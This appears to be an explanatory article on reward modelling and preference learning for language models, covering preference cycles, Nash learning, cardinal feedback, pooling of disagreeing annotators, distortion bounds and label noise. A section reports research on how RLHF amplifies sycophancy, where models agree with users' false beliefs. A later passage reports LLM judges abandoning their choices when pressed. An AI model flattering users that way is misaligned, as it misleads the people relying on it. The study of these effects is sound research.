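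Cycles almost disappear when whole chatbots are compared. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, but they found one when they used a random order and a single judgment per pair.

### Fitting one reward to a cycle

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No three scores can reproduce this. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all three pairs appear equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the model predicts 50% for every pair. These rewards therefore don't push RLHF towards any of the three, which is arguably fair.

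The tie disappears if some pairs appear more often than others. Suppose the data contain two comparisons of A with B for every comparison of the other pairs. By symmetry, C gets a reward of 0, A gets x and B gets −x. For every two comparisons with B and one with C, A wins 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 times on average, so

2σ(2x) + σ(x) = 1.7,

which gives x ≈ 0.16. A now has a higher reward than C, although C beats A 70% of the time. Doubling a different pair changes the winner:

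| Pair that appears twice as often | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| C and A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

Sampling is usually unequal when the responses come from a language model. If the model writes A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, then A is compared with B twice as often as either is compared with C. The reward therefore favours A partly because C is rare.

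In fully optimised RLHF with β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.16 multiplies A's odds against C by about five. The model now writes A 88% of the time, C 9% and B 3%. If the developers collect new comparisons from this model, most will be between A and C. A reward model trained on them scores C about 0.75 higher than A, and another round of training makes the model write C more than 99% of the time. B usually beats C, but judges would almost never see B because it now makes up fewer than one response in a million. The final result depends on where the process started and when it stopped, even though the judges' preferences never changed.

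Evaluators face a milder version of this problem when they compare every chatbot with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 chatbots using each one as the opponent, and only 20% kept the same place in every ranking. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjusting for length.

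### Dropping the single score

A general preference model avoids the problem by taking both responses as input and predicting the chance that one beats the other. It can learn that all three win rates are 70%. The simplest kind is a language model that processes the two responses together, but it needs a separate run for each pair, while a reward model needs only one run per response.

In 2024 Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper version that describes each response with several numbers instead of one. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the model can be

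P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. The model has to process each response only once, and comparing any two then takes one line of arithmetic.

A preference model doesn't say which response to produce when every response loses to another. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an answer in 2023, which they called Nash learning from human feedback. They treat training as a game between two language models. Each writes a response, and the preference model determines the chance that one beats the other. The aim is to find the model π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

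max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, no other strategy can beat the solution more than half the time. If one response beats all the others, the solution always produces it. In the 70% cycle, it produces A, B and C a third of the time each, however often each pair appeared in the data, provided the preference model's three win rates are accurate. In practice, the researchers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF.

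An equilibrium can be hard to justify to someone who just wants the best response. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. With equal sampling, A has the highest average win rate, 65%, and would get the highest Bradley–Terry reward. But the equilibrium produces A only 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%, because C beats A. The equilibrium guarantees a win rate of at least half against any rival, but not high average utility.

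Training is also harder, because a model that learns to beat its current rival may keep going round the cycle from A to C to B without settling. Munos and colleagues address this by training against a blend of the current model and the starting model. Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2024, in which one model plays against itself. The model samples several responses, and the reward for each is the share of the others that it beats. Both methods require new comparisons throughout training. Developers also lose a fixed score for filtering data or tracking progress, and best-of-n selection becomes a tournament that may have no clear winner.

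These drawbacks seem hard to justify by cycles alone, because few of the LLM judges' contradictions are strict cycles that persist when the responses are reordered. The case for accepting the drawbacks is stronger when annotators want different things, since pooling their judgments can create real cycles. But a general preference model will reproduce any pattern in its training data, including a cycle that exists only because the judge preferred whichever response came first.

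## What a comparison leaves out about quality and strength

Choosing the better of two responses doesn't record their level (how good they are) or the strength of the preference (how much better the winner is). This is true even if the judge never contradicts an earlier verdict and ignores position, tone and length.

Comparisons leave out the level of quality because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x therefore changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts. Suppose a judge would rate two answers about boiling eggs 7 and 6, and two answers about a drug dose 2 and 1. Each pair produces one win, so the comparisons don't show that both egg answers are good and both dose answers are bad. A reward model still outputs a number for all four, but the comparisons don't determine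 which prompt's answers should score higher.

RLHF doesn't need the absolute level of reward to choose among responses to one prompt, because only the differences between their rewards affect the result. The level matters when developers compare rewards across prompts, for example to discard poor training examples, or when a system has to decide whether its best answer is good enough to show.

### Letting the judge reject both

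Best-of-n selection always returns a response, even if every candidate is bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) found that the number of unacceptable responses it let through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. A likely reason is that each extra response to a hard prompt is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one.

Their remedy is to let judges reject every response. They give rejection a reward of zero, so a response's reward is the log of how often judges pick it divided by how often they reject everything. Suppose judges see two responses to each of two prompts:

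| | Pick A | Pick B | Reject both | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both usually good | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Both usually bad | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |

When judges pick a response, they pick A two-thirds of the time for both prompts, so ordinary comparisons would give both pairs the same reward gap of 0.69. The rejections show that only the first pair is acceptable. Rho and Lee generated responses in small batches and stopped once one passed this threshold of acceptability. A strict version of this method let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-n selection.

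The new zero point is the judge's standard for that prompt, which Rho and Lee expect to be higher for factual questions than for creative ones. A poem and a medical answer with the same reward are therefore equally far above what judges will accept, but not necessarily equally good. Developers have sometimes collected judgments about whether responses are acceptable but made little use of them. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could mark both responses as invalid, but its builders used that label only to discard pairs.

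### The same problem in personality tests

Psychologists have dealt with the loss of absolute levels in forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people to choose between statements about themselves instead of rating each one. A block of four statements might include "I manage to relax easily" and "I am careful over detail". The format prevents people from agreeing with everything, but traditional scoring gives everyone the same total. If the statement a person ranks first earns three points and the others earn two, one and none, everyone gets six points per block, so nobody can score above average on every trait.

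Psychologists call scores ipsative when they compare a person's traits only with each other. Such scores show whether someone is more careful than sociable, but not whether that person is more careful than someone else. They also distort correlations. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation between k ipsative scales is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five traits even if the traits are unrelated. Rewards learned from comparisons have a similar limit. They can show which of two responses to a prompt is better, but not whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

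Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011), in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, showed that a better statistical model can recover differences between people under certain conditions. Their Thurstonian item response model gives the chance that someone picks statement i, which measures trait a, over statement k, which measures trait b:

P(i over k) = Φ((−γ + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²)).

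Here η_a and η_b are the person's levels of the two traits, λ is how strongly a statement reflects its trait, γ is a threshold for the pair, and ψ² is the noise in each statement's appeal.

If both statements describe a high level of their trait and have the same λ, the answer depends only on the difference between the traits. But if k describes a low level, as in "I struggle to organize my paperwork", its λ is negative and the answer depends on the sum of the traits. Suppose one person is a standard deviation above average on both traits and another is a standard deviation below on both. With γ at 0, λ at 0.8 in size and ψ² at 0.36, both people pick i half the time when both statements describe a high level. When k describes a low level instead, the first person picks i 97% of the time and the second 3%. Each trait's level can be worked out from the sum and the difference together.

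In simulations with two traits, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares correlated estimated scores with the true ones. When all the statements pointed the same way, the correlation was about 0.35 for positively correlated traits and 0.6 for uncorrelated ones. Mixing the directions raised it to about 0.87 with 12 statements per trait and 0.92 with 24. They concluded that a questionnaire can do without this mix only if it measures many traits that aren't strongly positively correlated.

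In one study, 438 volunteers rated statements and then chose among the same ones. The two sets of scores correlated between 0.69 and 0.82, but the reliability of the forced-choice scores was about 0.1 lower.

Later simulations weakened the claim about many traits. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, found that scores remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits when all the statements pointed the same way. Mixing statements that point in opposite directions avoided this problem, but it makes the flattering answer obvious and so makes faking easier, and resistance to faking is a major reason for using forced choice.

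A better model of judges' choices can't recover the absolute quality of the responses unless some choices depend on it. The choice to reject both responses does depend on it, because a judge is more likely to reject both when both are bad.

### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model answers many prompts with the same parameters, so training that improves one answer can make another worse. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, developers need the strength of each preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers can't always settle such trade-offs with ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of the answers.

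The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one prefers model 1 because she cares more about the first prompt, and the other prefers model 2 because he cares more about the second. They would label every pair of responses identically, so any training method would give them both the same model, and one of them would get the model they like less. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

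In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. If only wins are counted, the second model beats the first by two to one.

They also found signs of such trade-offs in practice. In a DPO run, they tracked 100 examples that the model hadn't trained on. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

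A win rate measures how easily judges can tell which response is better, not how much the difference matters. Suppose one pair of responses is identical except for an obvious spelling error, and another contrasts accurate health information with dangerous advice. Judges would pick the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model, which infers strength from how often one response wins, would infer similar reward gaps for the two pairs.

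Other indirect signals may have the same weakness. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers preference strength from clues such as how long annotators take to answer, and compares these clues only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. This avoids mistaking slow reading for weak preference. But an annotator may spot a spelling error in a second and need a minute to recognise a dangerous dose, even though the dose matters more.

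### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers to choose the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. This is cardinal feedback, which measures the strength of a preference as well as its direction. The labelers made more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Choosing and stating an amount took them an estimated 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

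To train a reward model on a stated value w, developers can minimise

(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − w)².

The researchers used a version of this loss that trains the language model directly, as DPO does, and compared it with ordinary DPO. On new pairs, the cardinal version predicted the stated values with 56% lower squared error. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern that Bradley–Terry doesn't recover from choices. The comparison doesn't establish whether the amounts measure importance correctly, since only the cardinal model had trained on them.

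A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated values favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. Choices were therefore usually enough to identify the preferred model, but when the two methods disagreed, training on the stated values was right 92% of the time.

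The results from full training runs are weaker. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on the labelers' judgments:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
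| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because the cardinal version did better where more was at stake and worse on style. But both versions were close to chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the drift penalty. The overall figures were 50% and 65% with a weaker penalty, and both fell to 34% with a stronger one.

In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact differences, the cardinal version received 50% more reward on average. This result is closer to a best case, because real labelers can't report their preferences exactly.

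The labelers in these experiments saw both responses and stated the value of switching from one to the other. The study changed the response scale but kept the evaluation mode the same, so it doesn't test absolute ratings, and distinction bias could still inflate the amounts they stated.

Stated values don't restore the level either. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions r and r′ imply the same preferences between models whenever

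r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is positive and the same for every prompt. Knowing the strengths makes reward gaps comparable across prompts, but each prompt still has its own arbitrary constant.

Another objection is that strength of preference may not be comparable between people. A dollar means less to a rich labeler than to a poor one, and nobody in the study paid. The study divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which also removes any real difference in how much people care. Its theory largely avoids the problem by assuming that the goal is to satisfy one developer and that labelers supply information about that developer's preferences. The problem returns when the goal is to serve people who want different things.

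### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people value response X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while the other 40% value X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. Y has the higher average value, 0.66 against 0.40. But if everyone always picks the response they value more, X wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher than Y.

Random errors can reverse this result. Suppose each person follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values u, picking X with probability σ(β(u_X − u_Y)). This β measures how reliably people pick what they value more, and has nothing to do with the drift penalty in RLHF. The table shows how often X wins:

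| β | Picked by the 60% | Picked by the 40% | X's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 4% | 37% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.03% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost never | 53% |
| No errors | 100% | Never | 60% |

With β at 10, people who slightly prefer X often pick Y, while people who strongly prefer Y hardly ever pick X. Noisy choices therefore carry some information about strength of preference that error-free choices lack. Once β passes about 16, X wins again, so more careful judges would produce a worse reward. Noise indicates strength only if people make more mistakes when they care less. If judges always notice a trivial spelling error but often miss a serious medical one, their choices will make the spelling error look more important.

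Average value is a common goal, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recounts an argument for it from economics, a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow standard rules for choosing under uncertainty, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under those assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

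But developers still need a common scale for those utilities, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome. If they rescale each person's values so that the favourite gets 1 and the other response 0, X averages 0.6 and Y 0.4. X now wins, as it does with error-free comparisons. With only two responses, this rescaling removes all information about strength. The case for Y depends on the minority's gap of 0.8 really being worth eight times the majority's gap of 0.1.

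### Pooled comparisons count votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward learned from people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda count if all pairs appear equally often. The Borda count is a voting score, equal here to a response's average win rate against the alternatives. The reward gives this ranking because the best fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

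Under this rule, a third response can change which of two others has the higher reward, even if every judge sees only pairs and never makes a mistake. Suppose the example also includes a response Z that everyone values 0.1 less than Y. The majority ranks the three X, Y, Z, and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Y wins 40% of the time against X and 100% against Z, so its average is 70%. Y's reward is now 0.31 higher than X's, although nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed.

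Here the extra response happened to help the option with the higher average value. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, voting leads to the wrong result. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. Most customers prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This change does much more harm to low-income students than good to the majority.

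If everyone gave ratings that matched their true values, ordinary regression would learn the average value and keep the grant information. Ratings have this advantage only when people use the scale in the same way, and they often don't.

Pooled comparisons can also give the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, given a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because opinions differ much more about grant information than about most other content.

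Without such a condition, even unlimited error-free comparisons may not be enough to identify the option with the higher average value. Suppose the minority had valued X at 0.85 and Y at 0.9. The votes would be the same as before, but X would now have the higher average, 0.70 against 0.66. No method that uses only the votes can identify the right option in both cases.

Giving extra weight to strong preferences means catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Both comparisons and ratings can also reward dishonesty. In comparisons that include Z, the 60% who prefer X could falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, which would lower Y's average win rate from 70% to 40% and put X first. With ratings, they could exaggerate by giving X a 1 and Y a 0, which would raise X's average to 0.64 and lower Y's to 0.36.

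Preferences can conflict because judges use different criteria, as well as because the judges themselves differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which some judges had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. On pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments. The combined model had no information about which criterion a judge had used, just as a reward model has none about which annotators are rich.

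### How much average value can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate the largest possible loss. Their distortion ratio is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility obtained. In the original example, if error-free comparisons lead a developer to choose X, the ratio is 0.66 / 0.40, or 1.65.

They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the data contain unlimited comparisons. They consider one prompt at a time and look for the population with the worst ratio. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below

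(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when it is 4 and 5.00 when it is 10.

The formula comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest when two values are equal and flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for less than their full strength. With β at 10, the majority's gap of 0.1 moves its win rate 23 points away from 50%, while the minority's gap of 0.8, eight times as large, moves its win rate only 50 points.

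The paper reaches the limit with an example in which a small minority loves one special response and everyone else likes it slightly less than the rest. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of people value the special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other.

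The ratio makes this loss look larger than it is, since the difference is only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave all the choices unchanged but reduce the ratio to about 1.07. The distortion ratio therefore depends on the absolute level of the utilities, which comparisons can't measure.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning, which looks for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. For large β, their results are roughly:

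| Method | Worst-case ratio with no limit on drift | Worst-case ratio with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper limit |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

Nash learning matches the best possible guarantee, but it can't recover preference strength that the comparisons don't contain. When X and Y are the only options and there is no limit on drift, it picks whichever wins more often, as RLHF does.

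RLHF's exponential losses arise when the comparisons include many responses that the trained model can't easily produce. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, β is 10, and C appears in the comparisons about 20,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but 2 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses very slightly less often because those few people prefer it. A and B are rarely compared with each other, so B gets a higher reward than A.

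If the starting model almost never writes C, the limit on drift effectively leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF picks B, even though A's average utility (about 0.1) is 500 times B's (0.0002). Nash learning avoids this because it uses how A and B do against each other, however rarely that pair appears in the data.

This failure depends on differences of a few wins in 100,000 and on comparing responses very unlike the starting model's own output. Developers often sample the responses from that model. Gölz and colleagues prove only that RLHF's worst-case ratio can be at least about β in that case, and leave open how bad it can be. They also note that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different needs, so its top-ranked chatbot may not be the most useful on average.

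Losses in realistic data may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They divided people into overlapping groups and measured the ratio within each. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average ratio of 1.28. Their own method, which can give different groups different coffees, reduced it to 1.08.

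Brodkey and colleagues prove that the ratio for a group approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favourite that the model can produce. Serving groups separately avoids some conflicts that pooling would settle by counting votes. The experiment still treats the coffee ratings as people's true utilities, so its ratios are meaningful only to the extent that one person's ratings can be compared with another's.

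## How distorted labels reach the trained model, and ways to limit them

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or follow some feature of the responses. Suppose judges pick the better of two responses 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, and a fifth of the labels then flip at random. The better response is now labeled better 64% of the time and the gap falls to 0.57, but it still has the higher reward, so best-of-n selection would choose the same responses as before. In RLHF, the smaller gap acts like a stronger drift penalty. Lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, would offset most of this but not all, because larger gaps shrink proportionally more. The same errors would reduce a gap of 3 to 1.2.

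When labeling errors correlate with a feature of the responses, that feature becomes part of the learned reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), on bias from a rater's state at the time of labeling, gives an example in which a win rate moves from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the new win rate gives the favoured response 0.12 more reward. In fully optimised RLHF with β at 0.1, this multiplies that response's odds relative to the other by 3.3. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would only measure the 53% more precisely.

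Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the same scaling curve, only slightly less closely. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and to 75.7% when half were. A consistent shift in how annotators used the scale made almost no difference. A systematic error is therefore harmful only if it favours some kinds of response over others.

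### More selection brings more style

Suppose a model's responses vary in quality, q, and in how confident they sound, s. Both follow a standard bell curve, and neither depends on the other. With only random label errors, the learned reward is a multiple of q. If judges also favour confidence, it might instead be

r = q + 0.5s.

Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. With the first reward, best-of-n selection finds a response with an average quality of m. With the second, the average quality is m/√1.25 and the average confidence is 0.5m/√1.25:

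| n | Quality, random errors only | Quality, style bonus | Confidence, style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 |

At n = 64, the bonus lowers the quality of the chosen response by a quarter of a point, and that response sounds more confident than about 85% of the model's responses. Its average reward is 2.62, compared with 2.34 if the reward were just q, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the biased version was doing better.

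Quality still improves in this example because it is unrelated to tone. The outcome is worse when the favoured style conflicts with quality, as when a response agrees with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this with factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses earned more reward on average on 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made a model agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

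They also prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges exactly, agreement earns more reward on average only when the average log-odds favour it in comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. It isn't enough for judges to favour agreement in most of these pairs. Suppose they prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine kinds of pair out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average log-odds are −0.11, so correcting the user earns more reward on average. The experiment didn't trace the public models' rewards back to their training labels, so some of the models may simply have failed to recognise the right answer.

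Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change to training that would keep agreement from rising is to reduce the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and a language model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, having someone else label them would help, but they haven't tested this.

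Overrating a bad response does more lasting harm than underrating a good one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for a reward model that only approves or rejects. If it approves every right response and a share α of the wrong ones, and a share p of all responses is right, the chance that best-of-n selection picks a right one approaches

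p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as n grows. With p at 0.5 and α at 0.2, that is 83%, and no amount of further sampling raises it. If the reward model instead rejects some right responses but never approves a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%, only more slowly.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu's 50 annotators missed 91% of the 200 secretly swapped choices, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. This suggests that asking people to review or explain their labels will catch few errors. The 91% is not the share of labels that are wrong, because the swaps came after the annotators had chosen, and their original choices would have been the recorded labels. About a third of the justifications still described the response that the annotator had originally picked. The annotators also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs.

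Language models had a different weakness. When Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, nine objected almost every time. But when he described their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider it, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Asking an LLM judge "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check its labels.

In separate tests, Wu flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models on the result. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for a small model, and when 33% were flipped for a larger one. These figures are plausible, because in the calculation at the start of this section the gap halves at about 23% wrong labels for a true gap of 1 and 15% for a true gap of 3. The flipped labels were in addition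 to any errors already in the dataset.

Flipped labels only slightly lowered pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random errors rarely change that. A developer who tracks accuracy alone could miss a large reduction in the gaps between scores, whose size RLHF also uses.

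Besides shrinking the gaps, random errors raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half flipped, the labels contained no information, yet the small model's ranking of responses still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. Random labels can't have taught it to prefer long responses, so the tendency presumably came from the model itself and became more visible as the labels carried less information about quality.

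Label errors on close pairs did the most damage. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs in three different ways, and counted how often the small model's preferences on test pairs differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. Flipping random pairs changed 20% of its preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs and 40% for the closest. Position and style also influence judges most when two responses are close, so they tend to cause errors on the pairs where errors do the most damage.

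Flipping labels also made best-of-n selection worse. Wu used each reward model to choose among up to 64 responses and judged the choices with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, although the flawed reward model's own scores kept rising with n.

These experiments show that preference labels are fragile, but they don't show that comparison is the cause, because Wu didn't test ratings. Ratings can also be badly wrong. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from ratings. Nobody noticed the bug until months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

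### The label and the loss are separate choices

Developers can collect ratings and train on pairs, as with UltraFeedback, or collect pairs and train on single responses. An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time but still learns from pairs. Sun and colleagues dropped the pairwise loss and trained a classifier to predict whether a response had won its comparison. On two datasets, the classifier generally did better than a Bradley–Terry model.

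*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise comparisons to train a language model that writes a critique of a single response and then scores it. During training, the model scores each response in a pair several times, and each score earns a reward based on how well it separates the preferred response from the other. The trained model beat earlier models of this kind by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks and came close to the best models that read both responses together. It also takes less computation than comparing every pair. But the training labels still come from people who saw two responses side by side, so any distortion from the comparison remains.

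When developers already have ratings, they can fit each score directly or fit the differences between scores for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove when each is better. They assume that the reward is

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x),

where b(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, like the severity of a rater who scores all of them. Fitting differences removes this error.

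Taking differences also discards information. If most responses to a prompt are about equally good, the model learns little from their differences and could learn more by comparing scores across prompts. In a simulation with no prompt-specific error and few informative pairs, fitting the scores directly worked better than fitting differences, but fitting differences became the better method as the prompt-specific error grew.

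Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on responses from a small Llama model, scored by three existing reward models. They measured regret, the reward lost by taking the response that the new model scores highest instead of the best one. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret in all three cases, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10% to 24%. Few human datasets have close to 64 ratings per prompt. The proofs cover squared-error losses, and they leave open whether the same trade-off applies to Bradley–Terry.

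A pairwise loss can also help when one label is much more common than the other. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, and in one widely used dataset 73% of the steps are correct, which biases a model toward marking nearly every step as correct. Agrawal and colleagues turned these labels into pairs of one right and one wrong step. Their model marked 47% of wrong steps as correct, compared with 69% for an existing model. They also created many extra pairs by using later steps of a solution as wrong next steps, and trained on easy pairs before hard ones, so the loss may explain only part of the improvement.

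### What each way of collecting labels can fix

Changing the loss can't recover information that the labels lack, so the larger choices come earlier, when developers decide what to ask:

| Design | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allow ties | Arbitrary or style-based winners between equal responses | Differences in how readily judges declare a tie |
| Record strength of preference | Equal weight for trivial and important differences | Exaggeration from seeing the responses side by side |
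| Rate both responses, then compare | Loss of absolute level, and ties in the ratings | Contrast between the two responses |
| Score one response against a rubric | Influence of the other response | Severity, halo and gaps in the rubric |
| Ask several judges | Random errors | Biases the judges share |
| Repeat items with the same judge | Nothing directly, but it measures inconsistency | Biases the judge repeats |

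No design prevents every distortion. Swapping the order of the responses deals with position bias but none of the other problems. Analysing each response separately before comparing them, as PREPAIR does, can lower accuracy on ordinary pairs.

**Ties.** Allowing ties helps only if the training method can use them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Two versions of DPO with an explicit chance of a tie avoided the loss. One uses a model by Rao and Kupper, in which

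P(A wins) = σ(r_A − r_B − α)

and a tie accounts for whatever probability neither response wins. With α at 0.5, equal responses tie 24% of the time and responses two points apart tie 11% of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but its experiments used no human-labelled ties.

**Strength.** Most developers discard the strength of a preference, and *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of preference for Llama 2 by requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences:

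−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m),

where m is larger when the preference is stronger. Meta dropped m for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished with scale.

Gains from strength labels should be checked against a control that uses random strengths. *ResponseRank* tested its method with random strengths and still beat ordinary Bradley–Terry training on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, only informative strengths helped. A developer who tested only on new pairs from the same dataset could therefore credit the labels with an improvement that came from the training method. Asking labelers what they would pay gives finer distinctions, but the control is still necessary.

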